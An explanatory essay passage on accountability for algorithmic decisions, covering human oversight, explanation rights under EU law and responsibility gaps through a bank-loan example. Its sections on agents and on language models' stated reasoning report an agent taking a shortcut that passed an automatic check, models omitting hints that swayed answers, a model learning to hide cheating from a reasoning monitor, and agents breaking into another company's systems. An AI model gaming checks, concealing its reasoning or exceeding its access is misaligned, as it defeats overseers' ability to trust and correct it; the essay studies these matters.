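In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the promise of a human reviewer reassures people.

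Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence for the kind of oversight it proposes. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. If the agency could not show that its reviewers catch errors, it could not cite their presence to justify the system.

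The same rule would suit a bank. Before launching the scoring system, it could take some past applications from people who repaid, attach scores that recommend refusal, mix them into the officer's normal work, and count how many he approves. This would cost little compared with €100,000 a month in harm. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind the Greek study similarly complains that the effectiveness of oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

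The main worry about Green's proposal is that institutions will wrongly conclude from it that they can do without human reviewers. If tests show that reviewers add nothing, a bank may cut them to save their wages, leaving applicants with no one to appeal to. Even a reviewer who catches only one error in ten is valuable to the 20 people he helps each month. A human who can make exceptions may also be most useful in the rare cases that a test leaves out.

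Under Green's proposal, an agency whose oversight fails would have to find a better kind of oversight or give up the algorithm. A bank can also offer appeals without asking an officer to approve every decision. On appeal, the officer sees a case that somebody has reason to doubt, along with the applicant's own account of her income, and he could have an hour to review it instead of a minute. But appeals help only those who make them. If 20 of the 200 wrongly refused applicants appeal and half of them succeed, 190 would remain wrongly refused, so the bank would still need to review its aggregate results on their behalf.

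The promise of an appeal does not seem to reassure people affected by such systems very much. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain and found that welfare claimants were less willing than others to accept AI in decisions about benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that telling people they could appeal to a human administrator increased their trust only slightly. But the appeal in that study was hypothetical, and trust is a poor measure of whether appeals correct mistakes.

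### AI agents

A credit score is a single number, and a loan officer can at least compare it with the applicant's file. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, so a reviewer has much more to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, argues that people who hand a task to an agent also hand over the judgement about how to do it.

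In a test they cite, five cooperating agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word record. A person reading at normal speed would need half an hour to check the answer to this one question.

Checking only the final result is much faster but can miss serious mistakes. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to measure how a group of flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. This fly happened to be typical, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. A bank's agent might similarly judge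 an applicant's income from a single month, and nobody would notice until it assessed someone whose income varied.

People can also watch an agent while it works, but it acts faster than they can follow, and an early mistake can spread through many later steps. Asking for permission before each important action slows the agent down and turns the user into another reviewer who approves actions without time to understand them. Passi and Singh add that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop paying attention when it is nearly always right.

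They still see a role for human oversight. In their view, a user needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time, but most products concentrate on intervention. They recommend that developers show the few signs that reveal a failure instead of a complete log, and that operators give reviewers enough time, training and authority. Users can also set limits in advance, such as which files an agent may open or how much it may spend. The fieldwork covers only a few settings, but the mismatch between the speed of agents and human attention is not specific to one laboratory. For fast agents, setting limits in advance and reviewing aggregate results will probably matter more than approving each step.

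### What evidence would settle the dispute

A correction rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer. Suppose the officer overturns one in ten of the bank's 2,000 monthly refusals at random. He will correct 20 wrongful refusals, as in the example above, but he will also lend to 180 people who cannot repay. An officer who corrects the same 20 and makes only five bad loans is doing something valuable. A useful test has to count both the wrongful refusals a reviewer corrects and the bad loans he makes.

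The test also has to compare real alternatives. A bank could randomly assign applications to the model alone, an officer alone, an officer who sees the model's score first, or an officer who records his own opinion before seeing the score. In every group, the bank would also need to lend to some rejected applicants chosen at random. It should report results separately for minority applicants and run the test long enough to see whether officers lose concentration. No experiment described here does all of this.

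Two registered trials should provide some of the missing evidence. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) tests whether explanations and information about the context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, due to run until March 2027, tests whether people supervise an AI differently from how they supervise another person.

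Better evidence could show whether human reviewers reduce errors, and under what conditions, but not whether an applicant is entitled to a human decision even if the human does worse. Suppose a trial found that the model alone wrongly refused 200 people a month and that the model with an officer wrongly refused 220. Someone who believes that only a person may judge another person could still prefer the officer, but would have to explain to the 20 additional people why each should lose €500 for that principle.

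## The view that accountability requires explanation, and what explanations show

A loan officer and an applicant both need some idea of what produced a score before the officer can sensibly overrule it or the applicant can appeal against it. People who think accountability in general likewise requires explanation argue that a forum can hardly judge conduct it does not understand.

### Why a refusal needs a reason

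Suppose the bank's system scores each applicant with a simple formula, in thousands of euros, and approves the loan if the score reaches 10:

score = 0.4 × income − 0.6 × debt

An applicant earns €40,000, and the bank's records show debts of €15,000. Her score is 16 − 9 = 7, so the bank refuses her a loan. But the records are out of date, because she repaid €5,000 last month. With the correct debt she would have scored 16 − 6 = 10 and got the loan. She could spot the mistake at once if the bank told her which figures it had used, but if it tells her only that she did not qualify, she has nothing to contest.

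Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the result. It can name the main factors, show whether changing one would have changed the decision, or show why two similar cases came out differently. American law already requires people to give such explanations in some situations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would require the same of AI systems in those situations, so that nobody can avoid scrutiny by handing a decision to a machine.

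Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanation is usually feasible, because an examiner can run a model again with altered inputs. To find out whether race affected a refusal, she resubmits the application with only the race changed, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal its code. But a model can infer sensitive facts, such as age or gender, from shopping data. To test for this, the bank would have to collect the very information it is trying not to use. They would allow the bank to collect it, with rules against using it for anything else.

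Explanations cost money and take engineering time, so not every system should have to provide them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society expects an explanation when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, it would be useful to know about a mistake, and there is some reason to suspect one. A refused loan clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because an applicant may have no reason to suspect a mistake until she has seen the explanation. If a bank refuses 2,000 people each month, 200 of them wrongly, none of the 2,000 can tell without an explanation whether their own refusal was a mistake.

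### Three kinds of explanation

A forum may need to know how the system works in general, why it produced a particular output, or why people built and used it as they did.

| Question | Answer in the loan case | Records needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does the system work? | It rewards income, penalises debt and approves at 10 | The model, its documentation, its error rates for different groups |
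| Why this output? | An income of 40 and a debt of 15 gave a score of 7 | Her data, and the model version and cut-off in force that day |
| Why did people build and use it this way? | The vendor found that income and debt predicted default, and the bank set the cut-off to limit its losses | Design decisions, test results, rejected alternatives, the name of whoever approved the launch |

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If the bank published its formula, the applicant still wouldn't know that the bank had the wrong figure for her debt. If it told her the figure, she wouldn't learn that the vendor had trained the model mostly on data about salaried people, or that someone had noticed this and released the model anyway.

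Most technical work on explanation deals with individual outputs, which is enough for some legal purposes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that if race played an improper role in a loan decision, the law needs no further explanation, and the company can work out for itself whether the data or the algorithm was at fault. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires the actor to justify its conduct, so a forum would want to know who tested the model for discrimination and what they did with the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, that data protection law calls for justifying a decision more than for explaining the method behind it.

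### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, people commonly assumed that explaining a decision meant showing the inside of the model, which may contain millions of connected variables. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed instead telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the outcome they wanted. In their example, a lender refuses a woman a loan because she earns £30,000, and she would have got it if she had earned £45,000.

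A counterfactual explanation identifies the values of the variables that led to a score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally it describes the smallest change that would have altered the decision, which Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world". They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and do better next time. A company could provide them without disclosing its model, and Wachter and colleagues think it should do so for every automated decision, favourable or not.

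Suppose the applicant's debts really are €15,000, so that her score of 7 is correct and she is 3 points short. Each additional €1,000 of income adds 0.4 points, and each €1,000 less of debt adds 0.6. The bank could truthfully give her either of these explanations:

- She would have got the loan if she had earned €7,500 more (3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5).
- She would have got the loan if she had owed €5,000 less (3 ÷ 0.6 = 5).

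It could also offer a mixture, such as €3,000 more income and €3,000 less debt.

The smallest change depends on how one measures it. Owing €5,000 less is the smaller change in euros, but earning €7,500 more is smaller as a percentage, since it is 19 per cent of her income and €5,000 is a third of her debt. On a graph of income against debt, the nearest point at which the bank would approve her has her earning about €2,300 more and owing about €3,500 less.

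Wachter and colleagues do not settle on a measure of closeness. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, and that the choice should reflect what the person can change. Someone on a fixed public-sector salary, for example, would rather hear about her debt than her salary. But the bank chooses which counterfactuals to give her, and its interests may differ from hers.

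### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want the software to work, so the company has every reason to give the most useful explanation it can. A bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, so the bank has a reason to choose one she cannot dispute.

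Suppose the formula also deducts 3 points from applicants who live in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. A man there earns €40,000 and owes €10,000, so he scores 16 − 6 − 3 = 7. The bank can truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan if he had earned €7,500 more. It doesn't have to mention that he would also have got it if he had lived in a district where the deduction didn't apply.

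Another common method, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. Some versions compare the applicant with a reference group, which gives the bank a similar choice. If the bank compares the first applicant with all applicants, who on average earn €45,000 and owe €8,000, her lower income reduces her score by 2 points (0.4 × 5) and her higher debt reduces it by 4.2 (0.6 × 7). Debt is then the main reason for the refusal. If the bank compares her with homeowners, who on average earn €60,000 and owe €14,000, income reduces her score by 8 points and debt by only 0.6.

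Realistic models allow a much wider choice of explanations. Bordt and colleagues used a standard set of German credit data with 20 facts about each borrower, and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical borrower, fewer than half of the explanations generated from one model also worked for another kind of model that had reached the same decision. A vendor can therefore change the explanations by choosing between models that perform about equally well. The researchers also trained one model to recognise breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The two were hard to tell apart from their feature attributions.

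Some explanation methods feed a model invented cases and track how its answers change. Many of these cases resemble no real person, so a dishonest company can build a model that shows no bias on them but discriminates against actual applicants.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the fact are useless or even harmful when the parties' interests conflict. An examiner needs access to the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and with that access she can test the decisions directly. For example, she could submit a thousand applications that differ only in the applicant's district and compare the refusal rates.

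This is good advice for a regulator, but an applicant has no such access. Even a self-serving explanation might show her that the bank has the wrong figure for her debt. The law could also limit the bank's choice of explanation, for example by making it list every single change that would have reversed the decision, including a change of address. But the list might be very long for a model with many inputs, and the vendor could still choose which model to explain. The bank's explanations are therefore much better at exposing errors in an applicant's data than at exposing discrimination.

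### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using models that need no separate explanation. She points out that an explanation cannot match a complicated model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether hers is wrong.

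An explanation can also predict a model's output well and still be wrong about what the output depends on. Rudin's example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it may instead depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. If she is right, the scores could still be unfair, but the remedy would be different.

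COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. A form with fewer entries is also less likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. She suspects that vendors prefer complicated models partly because customers would not pay each time they used a rule short enough to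 fit on a card.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues worry that a general duty to explain could push companies towards worse models, but they would accept a slightly less accurate loan system if it allowed people to verify that it did not discriminate. If a readable model wrongly refused 210 applicants a month instead of 200, the ten extra refusals would cost €5,000. The bank can measure the difference on its own data, and Rudin's rule would give it a reason to do so.

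Her argument is convincing for credit scoring, where the data are mostly tables of income, debts and payments. It is weaker for systems that interpret images or free text, although she thinks developers can make some of those partly readable. A readable model helps applicants only if the bank lets them read it. Even then, they could not tell from the two-term formula above why the vendor weighted debt at 0.6, or whether anyone checked how that weight affects people with student loans.

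### Proof that the bank followed its rules

Banks and vendors often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets or help people cheat. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Kroll, Huey and colleagues show how a company could prove that it applied the same rules to everyone without revealing those rules. They also doubt that publishing source code would help much. Few people can read it, and in machine learning the code describes how the model learned, while the rule the model applies comes from the data.

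Their method begins with a cryptographic commitment. The bank computes a short string of characters from its scoring rule and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but the bank cannot later claim that it used a different rule, because that rule would not match. If an applicant sues, a court can order the bank to reveal the rule and check it against the string. A bank that had replaced a discriminatory rule with a neutral one would be unable to produce a match, and the court could assume that the original rule was discriminatory.

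The bank then makes two more commitments for each applicant, one to her data and one to the decision. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed decision. The bank could also prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been different.

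Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, extend the idea to explanations, in response to Bordt and colleagues. They use LIME, a popular method that generates cases similar to the applicant's, gives more weight to the closest ones, and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. The factors with the largest weights in that formula become the explanation. The company commits to its model in advance and proves that it ran LIME correctly on that model. The applicant also contributes to the random numbers that determine the generated cases, so the company cannot pick convenient ones.

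In tests on three standard datasets, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half and checking it took 0.12 seconds. At that speed, one server could produce proofs for the bank's 2,000 monthly refusals in about 50 hours, though a larger model might take much longer.

These proofs prevent some kinds of cheating without requiring anyone to trust the bank. But they cannot show that the rule is a good one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A bank could prove that it took 3 points off for everyone in the minority district, or that it correctly applied its formula to a wrong debt figure. *ExpProof* also leaves the vendor free to choose a model whose explanations look harmless.

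### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about what that meant, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025.

The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit scores. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although its profiling had treated her as unable to afford the €10. It also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information was not enough, but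 the authority that should have enforced the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation.

The Court of Justice found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way the person can understand. Merely handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it has the same weakness if the company can choose which change to mention.

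A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could then discover that an explanation contradicts the actual scoring, as the one in the Austrian case apparently did. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law and leaves the decision to the national court, so the customer's dispute was still unresolved after the ruling, more than five years after she had won.

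Article 15 gives this right at least for decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. Since the SCHUFA ruling, these include credit scores on which a lender relies heavily. If the loan officer really made the decision himself, the article might not cover the applicant's case.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, it applies when an operator makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a human is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the operator to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the right remains in place after the Digital Omnibus.

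Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists several exceptions to Article 86. The article does not cover safety systems for roads, water and energy supply, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. The applicant would therefore rely on the GDPR if the score effectively decided her case, and on Article 86 if the officer did.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right to explanation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The wording of Article 86 does not guarantee this. A bank could call income and debt the "main elements" of a refusal without telling the applicant what figures it had used. The article also does not require the bank to explain why it chose the system or accepted its error rate, so a regulator would have to ask for those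 reasons.

### Why the bank may be unable to explain

An operator can owe an explanation but lack the evidence to give it. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot describes how a decision can come from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions that different organisations control. For example, a bank may know its cut-off, while the vendor knows the model and a cloud company knows which version was running.

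Companies often log only an AI service's inputs and outputs. According to Piernot, they tend to leave out the model version, settings, thresholds and any later processing of the result. For systems that use language models, they may also leave out the prompt and the retrieved documents. Suppliers update their models, so a system that a bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant in March, and in June the vendor reduces the weight on debt from 0.6 to 0.4. When she asks for an explanation in July, the bank has a record of only her income, her debt and the refusal. It runs her data through the current model, where she scores 16 − 6 = 10 and would be approved. Unless somebody kept the March version, the bank cannot explain the refusal, and it may not know why it can't.

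The AI Act will require some of the necessary records. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Vendors and operators must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

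For most systems, however, Article 12 describes what the logs should make possible, such as detecting risks and monitoring the system in use, without listing what they must contain. A log could meet a loose reading of the article and still omit the cut-off. Six months is also short compared with the Austrian dispute. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that developers design systems to store enough data from each decision for someone to reconstruct and test it later. In the loan case, the bank would need to keep the figures the model received, the model's version and cut-off, the score, and a record of what the officer did with it. The bank would also need a contract requiring the vendor to keep old versions and make them available.

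Keeping such records creates risks for applicants too. A file that allows the bank to reconstruct every refusal contains the financial details of everyone it refused. A regulator could use those details to review the decisions, but they would be just as useful to thieves.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

Even a truthful explanation may not improve anyone's judgement. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga at the University of Texas. An AI system guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could overrule it. One group saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, another saw explanations that highlighted words related to gender, and a third saw no explanations.

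Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the system when the explanation highlighted gender. But neither these explanations nor ones that highlighted job-related words made participants more accurate than people who saw none. Those who saw job-related words often assumed the system was free of gender bias and overruled it less. Bordt and colleagues would fear this effect, because a bank that explains a decision by mentioning income and leaving out the district may reassure people without making its decisions any fairer.

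Simple models do not necessarily solve this problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who asked people to predict flat prices with the help of a model. People who could see a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

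These participants were looking at cases about other people, and most had no way to check the facts. The loan applicant knows what she owes, so an explanation might help her more than it helped them, but the experiments did not test this.

### Language models' stated reasoning

A bank might use a language model to assess applications or write the letters that explain its refusals. When the model gives an account of its reasoning, it is generating more text, which may leave out what actually influenced the answer even if it is fluent and looks like the explanation a forum wants.

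Researchers test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often for new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

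In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering, published as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

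Stated reasoning can still be useful evidence. In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers detected cheating on programming tasks much more reliably by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions alone. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning. So any misconduct mentioned in the reasoning is worth investigating, but a factor the reasoning leaves out may still have influenced the model.

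Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages do not indicate how current models behave. A bank can repeat the method on the model it uses. It could submit the same application with addresses in two districts, then check whether the decision changes and whether the letter mentions the address. If the decision changes and the letter mentions only income, the bank should not send such letters as explanations.

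### How to tell whether an explanation works

Researchers could test whether explanations help people spot faulty refusals by planting a fault, such as an outdated debt or a penalty for the wrong district, in 20 of 100 refusals. Some participants would receive only the refusals, others would also receive explanations, and all would decide which refusals to contest. This would be a better test than asking applicants whether they found an explanation helpful, because a misleading explanation can be satisfying.

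People who contest 30 of the 100 refusals at random will catch about six of the faulty ones. An explanation is useful if it helps them catch 15 with the same number of complaints. If it leads them to contest only ten refusals, two of them faulty, it has discouraged complaints without helping people identify the faulty refusals. The bank should choose the explanations, as it would in real life, and another group should be able to query the system directly. Comparing that group with the people given explanations would show how much a forum loses by relying on the bank's account.

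Researchers could also track people who act on what the bank tells them. Suppose the applicant pays off €5,000 and applies again with the same income. Her score is now 10, but if the bank has meanwhile raised its cut-off to 11, it will refuse her again. The first explanation was true when she received it, but she spent €5,000 of her savings acting on it and still did not get the loan.

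## Whether anyone can fairly answer for behaviour nobody foresaw

A bank can fully explain a refusal and still insist that nobody could have foreseen it. If that is true, it seems unfair to blame the vendor's engineers or the loan officer, yet the applicant has still lost her €500. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where no person meets the conditions for blame although it seems that someone should answer for the harm.

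### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term with an argument about machines that learn. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a learning machine, because it acts on rules that it picked up from data or experience.
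3. For some of the harms that such machines cause, therefore, nobody deserves blame.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. It must either blame people unfairly or find another way to deal with the harm.

The argument starts from how people already assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer's manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible instead. This division depends on a complete manual, which nobody can write for a machine that learns.

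One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and his company loses a lot of money because he misses a meeting. The lifts learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of the design. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

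Control is a matter of degree. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. Someone who trains a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it, and if the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. The bank's scoring model falls in between. If it stays fixed after training, the vendor can test it on thousands of past applications before the sale, so the second step of the argument is weaker for a credit score than for the lifts.

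The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would make choices of its own. The commander who sent it could not control those choices. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that an army fights justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, and he concludes that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias, by contrast, did not think giving up learning machines was realistic.

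Real accidents often leave more people with something to answer for. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which had an automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed its system had provided information that they lacked. These people had the knowledge they needed and a chance to speak up, so the machine's part in the disaster does not excuse them.

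### Foreseeing a rate and foreseeing an error

Before the sale, the vendor knows to expect about 200 wrongful refusals a month (2 per cent of 10,000 applications), but cannot tell which applicants will be wrongly refused. If the errors are independent of one another, the monthly number has a standard deviation of 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so it will fall between about 173 and 227 in 19 months out of 20.

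The companies can therefore foresee the total harm quite accurately, but not any particular error. Matthias argues in a footnote that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

This seems to set the bar for blame too high. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street does not know whom he will hit, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Foreseeing a rate of harm is not enough for blame, though. A health service that vaccinates a million children may expect one of them to have a severe reaction, and it is still right to vaccinate them. Blame depends on whether the person had a good enough reason to impose the risk and took reasonable steps to reduce it. If the companies decide against buying the data on irregular incomes, they are to blame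 for about 100 wrongful refusals a month, even though they could not have named any of the applicants in advance.

Blame is harder to assign for a kind of error nobody foresaw. Suppose a group of hospitals starts paying its staff through a new payment company in June. The model mistakes the payments for short-term loans, and the bank wrongly refuses 300 nurses on top of the usual 200 people. The vendor's figure of 2 per cent did not account for these errors, because the vendor measured it on data from before the change.

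Whether the nurses' refusals were foreseeable depends on how one describes them. Nobody predicted that the model would misread nurses' pay, but people who build such models know that data change and that models then make mistakes. Every harm is foreseeable under a description as vague as "the system may do some harm", so ignorance would excuse nobody, but if the description is precise enough, no harm is foreseeable and everybody would be excused.

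A sensible test is whether someone could have worked out what to do from what was known at the time. Anyone who knows that data change has reason enough to check every week whether refusals have jumped among the staff of any large employer. If the bank had done this, it would have found the problem after about 70 refusals and could have sent the nurses' applications to its loan officers. It is therefore to blame for the other 230 refusals, though perhaps nobody is to blame for the first 70.

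Once the industry knows about the nurses' case, vendors can no longer use surprise as an excuse for a similar one either. Nor can developers now claim surprise if their AI agents break into another company's systems, because OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026.

### Whether the fault lies in releasing the system

Many critics of the gap reply that companies have more control than the second step suggests. The vendor and the bank may not control each decision, but they decide whether to release the system, for which uses and with what safeguards. A drunk driver cannot control his car at the moment of the crash, but people still blame him because he chose to drink and drive.

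Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, makes a similar argument about the most capable AI models. Developers say that a model has "gone rogue" when it crosses a line in a situation that the people who drew the line did not foresee. In Singhal's view, this is "to report a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine". He borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which keeps slowing drivers down long after the engineer who ordered it has gone home. A model, he argues, similarly carries forward the choices of the people who produced its data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Singhal still keeps much of Matthias's first step, because he accepts that training can produce behaviour that none of these people anticipated. He would hold each of them to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

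Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from who is responsible for the executive's wait. That separation is hard to maintain, because by the same reasoning the drunk driver could accept blame for drinking but not for the crash.

The reply has a limit, however, because releasing an unpredictable system is a fault only if it was unreasonable. Suppose the bank's loan officers wrongly refused 260 people a month when they worked alone, and the scoring system reduces this to 200. The change helps 140 people whom the officers would have wrongly refused, but it harms 80 whom they would have accepted. If the companies have also taken every reasonable precaution, it is hard to see what they did wrong. The decision to use the system was right on the whole, but it still costs each of those 80 people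 €500.

Matthias gives a similar example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A healthy person who is told they have cancer may suffer badly, but the designers chose the less dangerous error, and no expert was available to check the result.

So the reply covers careless releases, but not some of the harm that follows from reasonable ones. Harm that is nobody's fault is not new. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm, partly because each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. The loan case is different because the public that pays for the Mars vehicle also benefits from the mission, while the refused applicants are only harmed.

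### Taking responsibility without being at fault

People often take responsibility for things that were not their fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think less of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did, and would expect him to want to make amends. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a formal version of this for war, in which a senior figure accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

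According to this reply, someone can answer for a harm even if Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for it. The bank's head of consumer lending could agree to answer for every wrongful refusal, whatever its cause. She would meet the applicant, explain what happened, reopen the application and pay the €500.

Matthias's account leaves room for such an agreement, because he already holds that an operator who has read a machine's manual accepts responsibility by switching it on. A manual for the scoring model cannot list every error, but it can state how many to expect and which applicants they are likely to affect. An operator who has read this and still uses the model knows roughly what she is accepting responsibility for.

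However, an agreement can give someone a duty without making her guilty. If the head of lending did nothing wrong, resenting her is as unfair after she signs as it was before. A company could also pay a junior employee to sign, creating the kind of scapegoat Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The arrangement is worth having only if the person who signs can change the system and has the money to put things right. It also depends on somebody volunteering, unless the law makes acceptance a condition of using the system.

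### One gap or several

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. He rejects the argument's first step, that a single set of conditions decides whether anyone is responsible. People can ask whether an act shows something bad about a person's character, whether the person can give reasons for it, or whether others should impose a sanction. If one of these questions doesn't fit a case, another may. The vendor's engineers may owe the applicant their reasons for training the model mostly on salaried people, even if they meant her no harm.

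*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) also divides responsibility into several forms, but concludes that each form can have its own gap.

| Gap | What is missing | In the loan example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have predicted the first nurses' refusals |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The loan officer cannot say why the score was low |
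| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | If the bank belonged to the state, officials might be unable to explain how the vendor's model lends public money |
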